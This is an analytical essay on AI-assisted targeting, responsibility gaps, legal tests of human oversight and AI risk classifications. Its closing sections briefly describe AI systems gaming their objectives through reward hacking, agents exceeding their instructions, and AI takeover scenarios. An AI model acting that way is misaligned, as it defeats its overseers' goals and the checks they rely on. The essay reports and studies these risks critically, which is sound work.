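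Maven's effective authority depends on what would have happened without it. Revolutionary Guard naval sites were high on Central Command's list, so planners working by hand might have chosen the same site from the same faulty entry. In that case the software passed on a mistake without adding to it. But without Maven, planners might have prepared fewer targets and left the school out. People might also have checked more carefully if they had not expected the software to do it. The investigators could test the first two possibilities by examining how Maven ranked the site and what the planners would have struck with fewer targets, but staff expectations are harder to reconstruct.

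After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that the check was technically possible before February, but not that Palantir had agreed to provide it.

### Speed and its costs

The military argument for AI support starts with the disadvantage of being slower than the enemy. In March, Cooper said that AI tools let commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The planners of the first assault hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. If a fast attack shortens a war, it may save lives on both sides. Rivals are automating too, and War on the Rocks, which favours tighter oversight, accepts that matching them is a baseline requirement.

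People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification. At Minab the crucial fact was in a neglected record, and software should be better than a tired analyst at searching thousands of records for contradictions. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger officer, describes authorising fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009, when two of his men were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his reports might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat, where it would have to judge people's intentions.

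Critics say that armed forces have used the time saved to strike more targets, not to check them more carefully. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, says that such harm often comes from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards what a strike did, because then nobody learns whether the tools help.

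War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision. That overstates the pressure on any one person, since many people worked at once and prepared targets in advance. The more important effect is on the number of mistakes, which can rise even when each strike is less likely to be wrong. Suppose careful use of AI halves the share of targets that are wrong, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but also lets a military strike four times as many. A campaign that would have hit 3,000 targets without AI, 6 of them wrongly, would then hit 12,000, 12 of them wrongly.

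Speed is easiest to justify for defences such as Patriot, where waiting means being hit. It is much harder to justify for strikes on a building that has stood in the same place for years. A military may need to strike such targets all at once to achieve surprise, but planners can choose them gradually and check the list months before a war. War on the Rocks suggests having a second AI argue against each proposed target. The second AI might have found the 2019 note if it had been able to search the system where the analyst left it.

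### The Geneva talks and US policy

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India.

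The review conference of 16–20 November ended early on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before.

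Even a binding treaty might not restrict Lavender, Gospel or Maven, because their users say a person approves every strike. The laws of war already apply to the use of these systems, including the duty to take feasible precautions, on which the UN mission based its finding about Minab.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

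The directive may soon change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic, which refused to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude model was also part of Maven and helped to rank targets in Iran, so the line between decision support and autonomous weapons already matters in contracts as well as in the talks in Geneva.

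In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. If Petraeus is right, a human already had that authority at Minab. A rule meant to prevent that kind of failure would also have to specify what the person must check, and how recent the evidence must be, before approving a strike.

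## Who is responsible, in ethics and in law

An officer could follow a strict rule on what to check before approving a strike, and the strike could still kill the wrong people. Most of us would feel that somebody should answer for the deaths. But since 2004, some philosophers have argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for certain harms, because nobody had enough control or foresight. They call this a responsibility gap. Courts and legislators have to settle the question sooner than philosophers do, and they have begun to write tests for whether a person or a machine made a decision.

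### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. A manual tells the owner what a device does in normal use, and an owner who uses it that way takes over responsibility from the maker. Everyone knows how a candle works, so someone who burns down a house with one is solely responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode and can't control the explosion.

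Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts keep adjusting to the flow of passengers. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that. The manufacturer can argue that the learning method was sound and that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. A machine that learns by trial and error will make errors, so one bad result doesn't prove that the design was bad.

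The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
2. For some outcomes of learning machines, neither the makers nor the operators could do so.
3. A machine can't be responsible.
4. Nobody, therefore, is responsible for those outcomes.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible when a weapon that chooses its own targets commits a war crime. Suppose a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the programmers, who can't predict the choices of a machine that learns and may have warned the buyers that this could happen. It is also unfair to blame the officer who sent the aircraft into battle, if the aircraft really chose its own target. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering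 that we would recognise as suffering. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to bear the blame themselves. Because a just war requires that someone answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

He did not think this applied to the weapons of 2007, which he likened to artillery shells that may land off target. But he noticed that a version of the problem arises even when a person fires. A fighter pilot who relies on AI to tell friend from foe may kill the wrong people because its information is wrong. The approval of the strike on the school in Minab seems closer to this case than to that of the robot aircraft.

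### Objections to the premises

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue against the premise that responsibility requires control and foresight. People often fall short of this standard themselves. Hunger, fatigue and unconscious bias affect our decisions, and we may sincerely give a reason for an action that isn't the real one. If gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, humans would have little of it. Vallor and Vierkant accept that some of the psychology behind this is contested. The argument also shows only that the premise is too strict, since it still seems wrong to blame someone who had no control at all over an outcome.

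The usual objection to the premise about makers and operators is that someone chose to use a machine that could be expected to behave unpredictably. Matthias himself allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Vallor and Vierkant report the standard reply, that refusing to use such machines makes little sense once they are useful and safer overall.

That reply may show that the choice was a good one, but people can be responsible for good choices too. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 50 of every 1,000 cancers and a new system misses 30, including 20 that the doctors would also miss. The system finds 30 cancers that the doctors would have missed, and misses 10 that they would have found. The hospital was right to buy the system, and it knew that about ten patients would be worse off, though not which ones. It can explain its choice to each of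 them. This leaves a gap in responsibility only for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, which are probably much rarer than harms whose individual victims nobody could predict.

The premise that machines can't be responsible is the hardest to reject. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems like organisations, which we already hold responsible although they have no feelings of their own. But a fine on a company costs its owners money, and a prosecution may frighten its managers, whereas software has nobody inside it who would mind a penalty. Vallor and Vierkant add that the people behind an AI system may be nearly as insulated from the consequences, because in a large organisation those who build it seldom have to face those it harms. They call this a vulnerability gap, and consider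 it a bigger problem than missing control or foresight.

### Nobody responsible, or nearly everybody

Tigard (2020) uses a dilemma in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* to argue that no such gap exists. If we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine cannot bear blame, then nobody is a proper target of blame, and the demand for one was mistaken. On this view, if a machine without defects kills someone and the people using it did nothing wrong, the death is like one caused by lightning.

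The second half of the dilemma is less convincing than the first. Unlike an AI system, a storm has no designers, owners or customers, and nobody profits from it. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a self-driving vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and they doubt that a corporate fine without personal blame would satisfy the victims or the public. Tigard makes a better argument, that responsibility is flexible. We already hold people to account for dogs that bite unpredictably, and we can demand that a system do better without proving that somebody was at fault.

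Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI is involved in a harm, many people are responsible rather than no one. On his account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. We wouldn't blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and drove on. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

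Kiener then imagines Carol, who designed a self-driving car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up. Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Either choice alone would have been harmless, but together they cause a crash. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, as must the engineers, testers and regulators whose work contributed to it, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when someone else is responsible too.

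This partly meets Sparrow's concern. One of his reasons for insisting on responsibility was that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the person died. Kiener gives them several people to ask, but no one to punish. Each of twenty people may owe them no more than an answer such as "I did my best, but I failed". *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes Matthias's gap as one of culpability, or deserved blame, and that kind of gap can remain even when many people owe explanations.

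When several parties are responsible, there is also the question of who pays. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often breathed in the fibres at several jobs, and nobody could tell which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule so that a victim of this disease could recover full compensation from any one of them. If a man spent six years with one firm and four with another that has since gone bankrupt, the Lords' rule could leave him with 60% of his compensation, while Parliament's rule lets him recover all of it from the first firm. A person harmed by Carol's software and Dan's tyres would face the same problem if Carol's company had closed.

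### The moral crumple zone

When many people contributed to a harm, the easiest to blame is usually whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can absorb moral and legal blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This shift of blame may be accidental or deliberate. In one of her cases, Three Mile Island, much of the blame fell on the operators even though they had followed their training in response to misleading readings.

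A crumple zone is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap, since someone gets too much of the blame instead of nobody getting any. Identifying one requires showing that the person's share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. Showing that the nearest person was punished is not enough, because that person sometimes deserves it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel as safety operator. The official investigation is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the timeline from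 it:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes | The car has been driving itself since about this time, with nothing for the operator to do |
| 6 seconds | The operator is looking down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | The software classes her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", because nobody had programmed it to expect a pedestrian outside a crossing |
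| 1.5 seconds | The software first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The car begins to slow and warns the operator |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the wheel |

A fifth of a second is about the minimum human reaction time, so the warning was useless. Engineers had made the software wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had relied on the operator to act in the meantime. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

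An operator watching the road would not have needed the warning, though, because she would have had several seconds to react. Tempe's police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. According to Fortune (2019), the actual operator was watching a video on a mobile device.

Fortune also reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, while its competitor Cruise used two. The testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Chiodo and colleagues add that Uber expected operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake for the whole drive, without touching either, because touching them would end self-driving mode. Hardly anyone could keep that up for long, and Bainbridge had described a half-hour limit on attention 35 years before. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would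 have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber as a company. The following year a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator and that the law failed to hold the company to account. That is nearly right about criminal liability, but Uber also reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The terms were not disclosed, and a settlement doesn't establish fault.

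Elish's idea fits this case only in part. The operator did have control, because she could have braked if she had looked up, so it is hard to call her an innocent scapegoat. But a second crew member, a working emergency brake or better software might each have saved Herzberg, and the operator had no say over any of them. If Kiener is right, she and Uber were both fully answerable, but only she got a criminal record.

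The case isn't evidence of a responsibility gap, because both contributors could have foreseen this kind of accident. If nobody programs a car to expect people crossing in the wrong place, it will eventually encounter someone doing so.

### Meaningful human control

Many people who worry about gaps and scapegoats want a standard for how much control people must have over a machine. The campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase with two conditions, which Baum and colleagues describe.

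The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would have been different had those reasons been different. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Because tracing requires an understanding of the system's abilities but not the ability to predict everything it does, somebody could meet it even for one of Matthias's learning machines.

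The claims officer who signs 200 recommendations a day and properly checks 20 is a good test case. The software is right 95% of the time, so for most files it tracks the reason that should matter, which is whether the policy covers the claim. But if its mistakes come from scanned letters it can't read, it would refuse those claims whatever the letters contained. For those claimants it doesn't track that reason at all, and an officer who skims the file doesn't correct this.

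The officer knows the policy but may not know which files the software misreads. An engineer may know the error rate but not that the officer skims most of the files. A manager who knows about both the error rate and the skimming, and who set the target of 200 files a day, comes closest to meeting the tracing condition, although her name appears on none of the refusals. If no such manager exists, nobody has meaningful control of the process, even though a person signs every decision.

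The definition's main weakness is the phrase "relevant reasons". Baum and colleagues point out that the framework leaves open which reasons count and whose they are. For example, software that refuses every doubtful claim may perfectly track an insurer's wish to cut costs. They describe one attempt to fill this gap, which separates immediate reasons from more distant ones such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond correctly to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still conflict with its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, software might apply the insurer's rule on incomplete forms correctly and still defeat the policy's purpose of paying people what they are owed. Listing the more distant reasons would help, but the insurer and the claimant would disagree about which to include.

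Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, support the idea but report that it has no universally accepted definition, that international humanitarian law hasn't adopted it, and that its unclear scope makes it hard to use directly in legislation. For example, a regulator would need to know whether software that tracks the right reason in 95% of files passes, and the theory sets no threshold. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, show that requiring a human in or on the loop is easy to write into a rule but doesn't ensure that the person can intervene when it matters.

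### How the law settles who decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, people usually have the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

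The word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by adding a person who signs the decision. EU regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a company can also split the work, so that one firm calculates and another decides.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a split on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, treating the calculation as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, so the applicant risked getting an explanation from neither. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly"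 on it when deciding on a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The ruling comes close to a legal test of effective authority, because the judges looked at the score's effect on the outcome rather than at who gave the final answer.

The judgment doesn't ban credit scoring, since the exceptions still apply. In February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure that produced their score, and that a complex formula is not enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could fully automate a decision for a contract even where a person could have made that decision. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

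The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act also lets ministers define meaningful involvement further. It is otherwise more permissive than the EU rule, since companies can make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

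California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

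| Rule | What makes a decision automated | Status in December 2026 | The 180 files that the claims officer skims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 and SCHUFA | No real human part, or a score on which another firm draws strongly | In force | Probably automated |
| UK, Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 | Probably automated |
| California, privacy rules | No person who understands the output, reviews it with other information and can change the result | Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027 | Fail the test, though insurance claims are not on the list of covered decisions |

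The same officer would pass all three tests on the 20 files that get a proper check. A claimant's rights may therefore depend on whether their file was one of those 20, and neither the claimant nor a regulator could easily find out.

These laws also give companies an incentive to make poor human review look better than it is. If a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the claimant loses the special rights that come with an automated decision, including the right to contest it, and the company escapes the duties that go with them. Improving the review would have the same effect but costs more. The California test makes pretence harder than the other two do because it covers what the reviewer looked at. Requiring companies to record which files their staff opened would still help.

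### When the vendor may be liable

US discrimination law starts with whether a company took part in rejecting someone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the maker of the hiring software rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and got none of them. He says one rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

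Workday, sued over its software for screening job applicants, argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The complaint alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, screening candidates, and that its software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States who say the software screened them out. Both rulings came before any trial, and neither decided whether the software discriminated.

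The theory still matters because each employer sees only its own rejections, while the vendor's software may handle a candidate's applications to dozens of employers, so the vendor is much better placed to notice a pattern. The theory would also make the crumple zone less likely, because blame would no longer fall first on a recruiter who followed a biased recommendation, as most participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did. Employers would remain liable for their own hiring. A vendor could fairly object to being held responsible for settings its customers chose, and a trial would have to determine whose choices produced the rejections.

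### The duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act

The rules described so far apply after a decision has affected someone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier and requires companies that build high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. The aim, quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,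 training and authority.

Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. As a result, nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret the word "effectively".

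Chiodo and colleagues criticise Articles 14 and 22 for focusing on the end of the process, when a person can do little except accept or reject the machine's output. They want lawmakers to describe the kinds of human involvement they expect, including questions the system must ask a person earlier in the process. Longer exchanges also make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake, so a rule that improves decisions this way could make it harder to assign liability for the remaining bad ones.

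Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a harsher criticism, which Kandikatla and Radeljić quote. He argued in 2022 that people can't do what oversight policies expect of them, so these policies legitimize governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer a complaint about its software by pointing to the official who reviews each case. The evidence on reviewers who miss most errors makes this a serious worry. The Polish employment advisers are a real example, since they could override an algorithm but seldom had the time or support to do so.

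Article 14 is more realistic about human oversight than some of the policies Green criticized. It mentions automation bias and places the first duty on the company that builds the system instead of on the official who signs. But it sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. Green would instead require institutions to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to open that justification to public scrutiny. Under such a rule, the claims officer's employer would have to show its regulator that the officer caught about 8% of the errors planted in a test.

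## How these risks are classified

A regulator is more likely to ask for that kind of evidence if its list of AI risks includes reviewers who miss errors. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) merged 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of which appeared after 2020, into one scheme with 24 kinds of risk. The average document covered eight of the 24.

Critch and Russell (2023) argue in *TASRA* that a classification is useful only insofar as it reveals overlooked risks or shows where to intervene. Sorting AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every disaster but do neither. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) warn that some risks become "orphaned", meaning that earlier writers described them but current discussion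 leaves them out, sometimes only because they are unfashionable.

The choice of category also affects the remedy. If an insurer classifies the claims officer's unread refusals as human error, it will probably send the officer on a course. If it classifies them as software failure, it will buy better software. Neither remedy changes the target of 200 files a day, and the insurer may overlook the target if its scheme has no category for faults in how the officer and the software work together.

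### Whose agency causes the catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger cover only catastrophes that would kill everyone or end civilisation, and they classify each one by the AI's power and the agency behind the catastrophe. Power ranges from narrow AI, which is good at a limited range of tasks, to an AI that has taken over the world. Agency can lie with people, the AI, the relationship between the two, many agents at once, or no agent. They expect AI's power to grow over time, so the power level suggests how long people have to prepare, and the type of agency suggests whom to watch.

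The column for the relationship between people and AI has three entries. The first is an unaligned AI with a goal unrelated to human values, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The second is an AI that misreads human values, such as one that covers the universe in smiley faces when told to maximise happiness. The third is an AI that faithfully serves malevolent people.

All three entries concern the AI's goal. Neither a reviewer approving something she hasn't read nor the Patriot crew's shootdown of the F-18 involves a fault in that goal, so both cases would have to go under human error. The relationship column is also empty for narrow AI, probably because Turchin and Denkenberger treat an AI as a full agent only once it has a model of itself and its own final goals.

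Algorithms that shape what people choose have no clear place on the grid. Turchin and Denkenberger exclude the distortion of human values from their subject. Their nearest entry is a "super-addictive drug", which they list under AI without agency. That might describe an app that keeps people watching, but an algorithm can adjust to each user and a drug can't.

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a real accident usually combines errors at several levels, from regulators down to operators, but they think most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate there. They list the Uber crash in Tempe as a human error because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, but they recommend preventing such crashes by improving the car's ability to recognise pedestrians. Both points are reasonable, so it is hard to say whether the driver or the software was the main contributor.

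### Who built the technology

Critch and Russell classify harms to a whole society with a series of yes-or-no questions. They borrowed the form from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers divide a failure into branches that together cover every possibility.

| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
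| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4, wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5, criminal weaponisation (if yes, Type 6, state weaponisation) |

The first question addresses a weakness Critch and Russell saw in an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which relied on the assumption that a system's creators share an intention. When many systems from different companies interact, there may be no shared intention to classify.

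A fictional story illustrates Type 1. Scientists release a free algorithm that uses public data to answer questions about anyone. Employers use it to turn away applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders then struggle to find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests feeds back into the predictions. The employers and the police decide separately, but their decisions help make the predictions come true.

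Critch and Russell conclude that harms of this type call for rules that cover everyone involved, and compare the problem to food safety. Nobody can perceive the small amount of lead in a single meal, so regulators classify and test what people eat.

The story doesn't quite fit the decision tree. One group of scientists created the algorithm, so the answer to the first question should be yes. But no single group controls how the algorithm is used, and Critch and Russell mention use in their description of Type 1 but leave it out of the question. The later questions also concern what the creators expected and intended. For a joint human-AI system, the expectations of the people who use the technology to make decisions matter at least as much. Two insurers could buy the same software, one checking every file and the other a tenth of them, and both would be classified the same way.

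### Accident, misuse and structure

Many discussions of AI risk divide it into accidents, where a system does harm that nobody wanted, and misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, structure, meaning the conditions in which people build and use AI, such as competition. They argued that talk of accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before a harm and away from whatever made that step likely.

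David Krueger, who led the study of recommenders that change their users' interests, has also criticised the division into accident and misuse. He argues that it leaves out much of the danger, and that "accident" is a misleading word for the result of a risk that people took knowingly. For example, a company might release a system it believes to be dangerous because a rival is about to release one. The company doesn't want the harm, so this isn't misuse, but calling the harm an accident would be misleading because the company knew the risk.

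Both of the other schemes have a category that fits that company. Critch and Russell would call its conduct wilful indifference. Turchin and Denkenberger have a column for people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for their own gain. They put the word in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are doing the same.

People use "structural" in two senses. Chin notes that it often refers to risks that develop through feedback loops and cascades, as distinct from competitive pressure. The flash crash was structural in that sense. The claims office fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense better, because its daily target makes unread refusals almost certain. The two cases have different remedies, since a circuit breaker can interrupt a cascade like the flash crash, while only a manager can lower the claims office's target.

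### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, a team based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 documents. They coded the risks by cause, recording what entity brings about the harm, whether it does so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after the AI goes into use. They also sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

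A risk's causing entity can be AI, human or other. In the March 2026 version, 42% of the risks with enough detail to code were attributed to AI, 38% to humans and 21% to other. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and one passage gives 37% for humans.) "Other" covers risks that arise from human-AI interaction and risks whose cause the original document left ambiguous or didn't specify.

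About 310 of the 1,480 coded risks fall under "other", but that total doesn't separate joint failures from vague descriptions. The definition on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, doesn't mention interaction. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes into human and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from both. They also found that the documents they reviewed rarely explained how the two interact.

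How a risk is coded affects the advice for addressing it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to human decisions through training requirements and those attributed to AI through technical standards. They suggest nothing comparable for the remaining fifth of risks. Some joint failures would need other remedies, such as a lighter workload for reviewers or a delay before an action takes effect.

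Among the 24 subdomains, the subject of joint human-AI failure falls mainly under 5.1, 5.2 and 7.1, with cascades between machines under 7.6.

| Subdomain | What it covers | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | People trust or depend on AI too much | Automation bias, rubber-stamping |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce their control | Lost decision authority, some choice shaping |
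| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI acts against the goals of its designers or users, for example through reward hacking | Specification gaming, some agents that exceed their instructions |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI systems conflict, collude or set off cascading failures | Tight coupling between machines |

The Repository has no entry for tight coupling between a person and a machine. It also has no entry for the sequence in which an agent games its objective (subdomain 7.1) and a tired reviewer approves the result (5.1), although its scheme allows a risk to span more than one subdomain. It doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks affect one another. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether independent users would classify a new risk the same way.

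### What experts and companies make of the categories

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate the Repository's 24 risks. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in subdomain 5.2, the loss of human agency.

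The panel did not place 5.2 among the five most severe risks, so its mean severity was no higher than that of the fifth, false information, which scored 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts also estimated the chance of each risk causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the panel's average estimate was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Since 5.2 was not one of those five, its average was between 5% and 10%.

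There are reasons to discount those high numbers. A loss of $100 billion is much smaller than what most people mean by "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

Overreliance (5.1) ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale may miss some of what worries them. Overreliance may also score low on severity because much of its harm occurs through other risks. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI, an expert could count the patient's injury under overreliance or under the AI's lack of capability.

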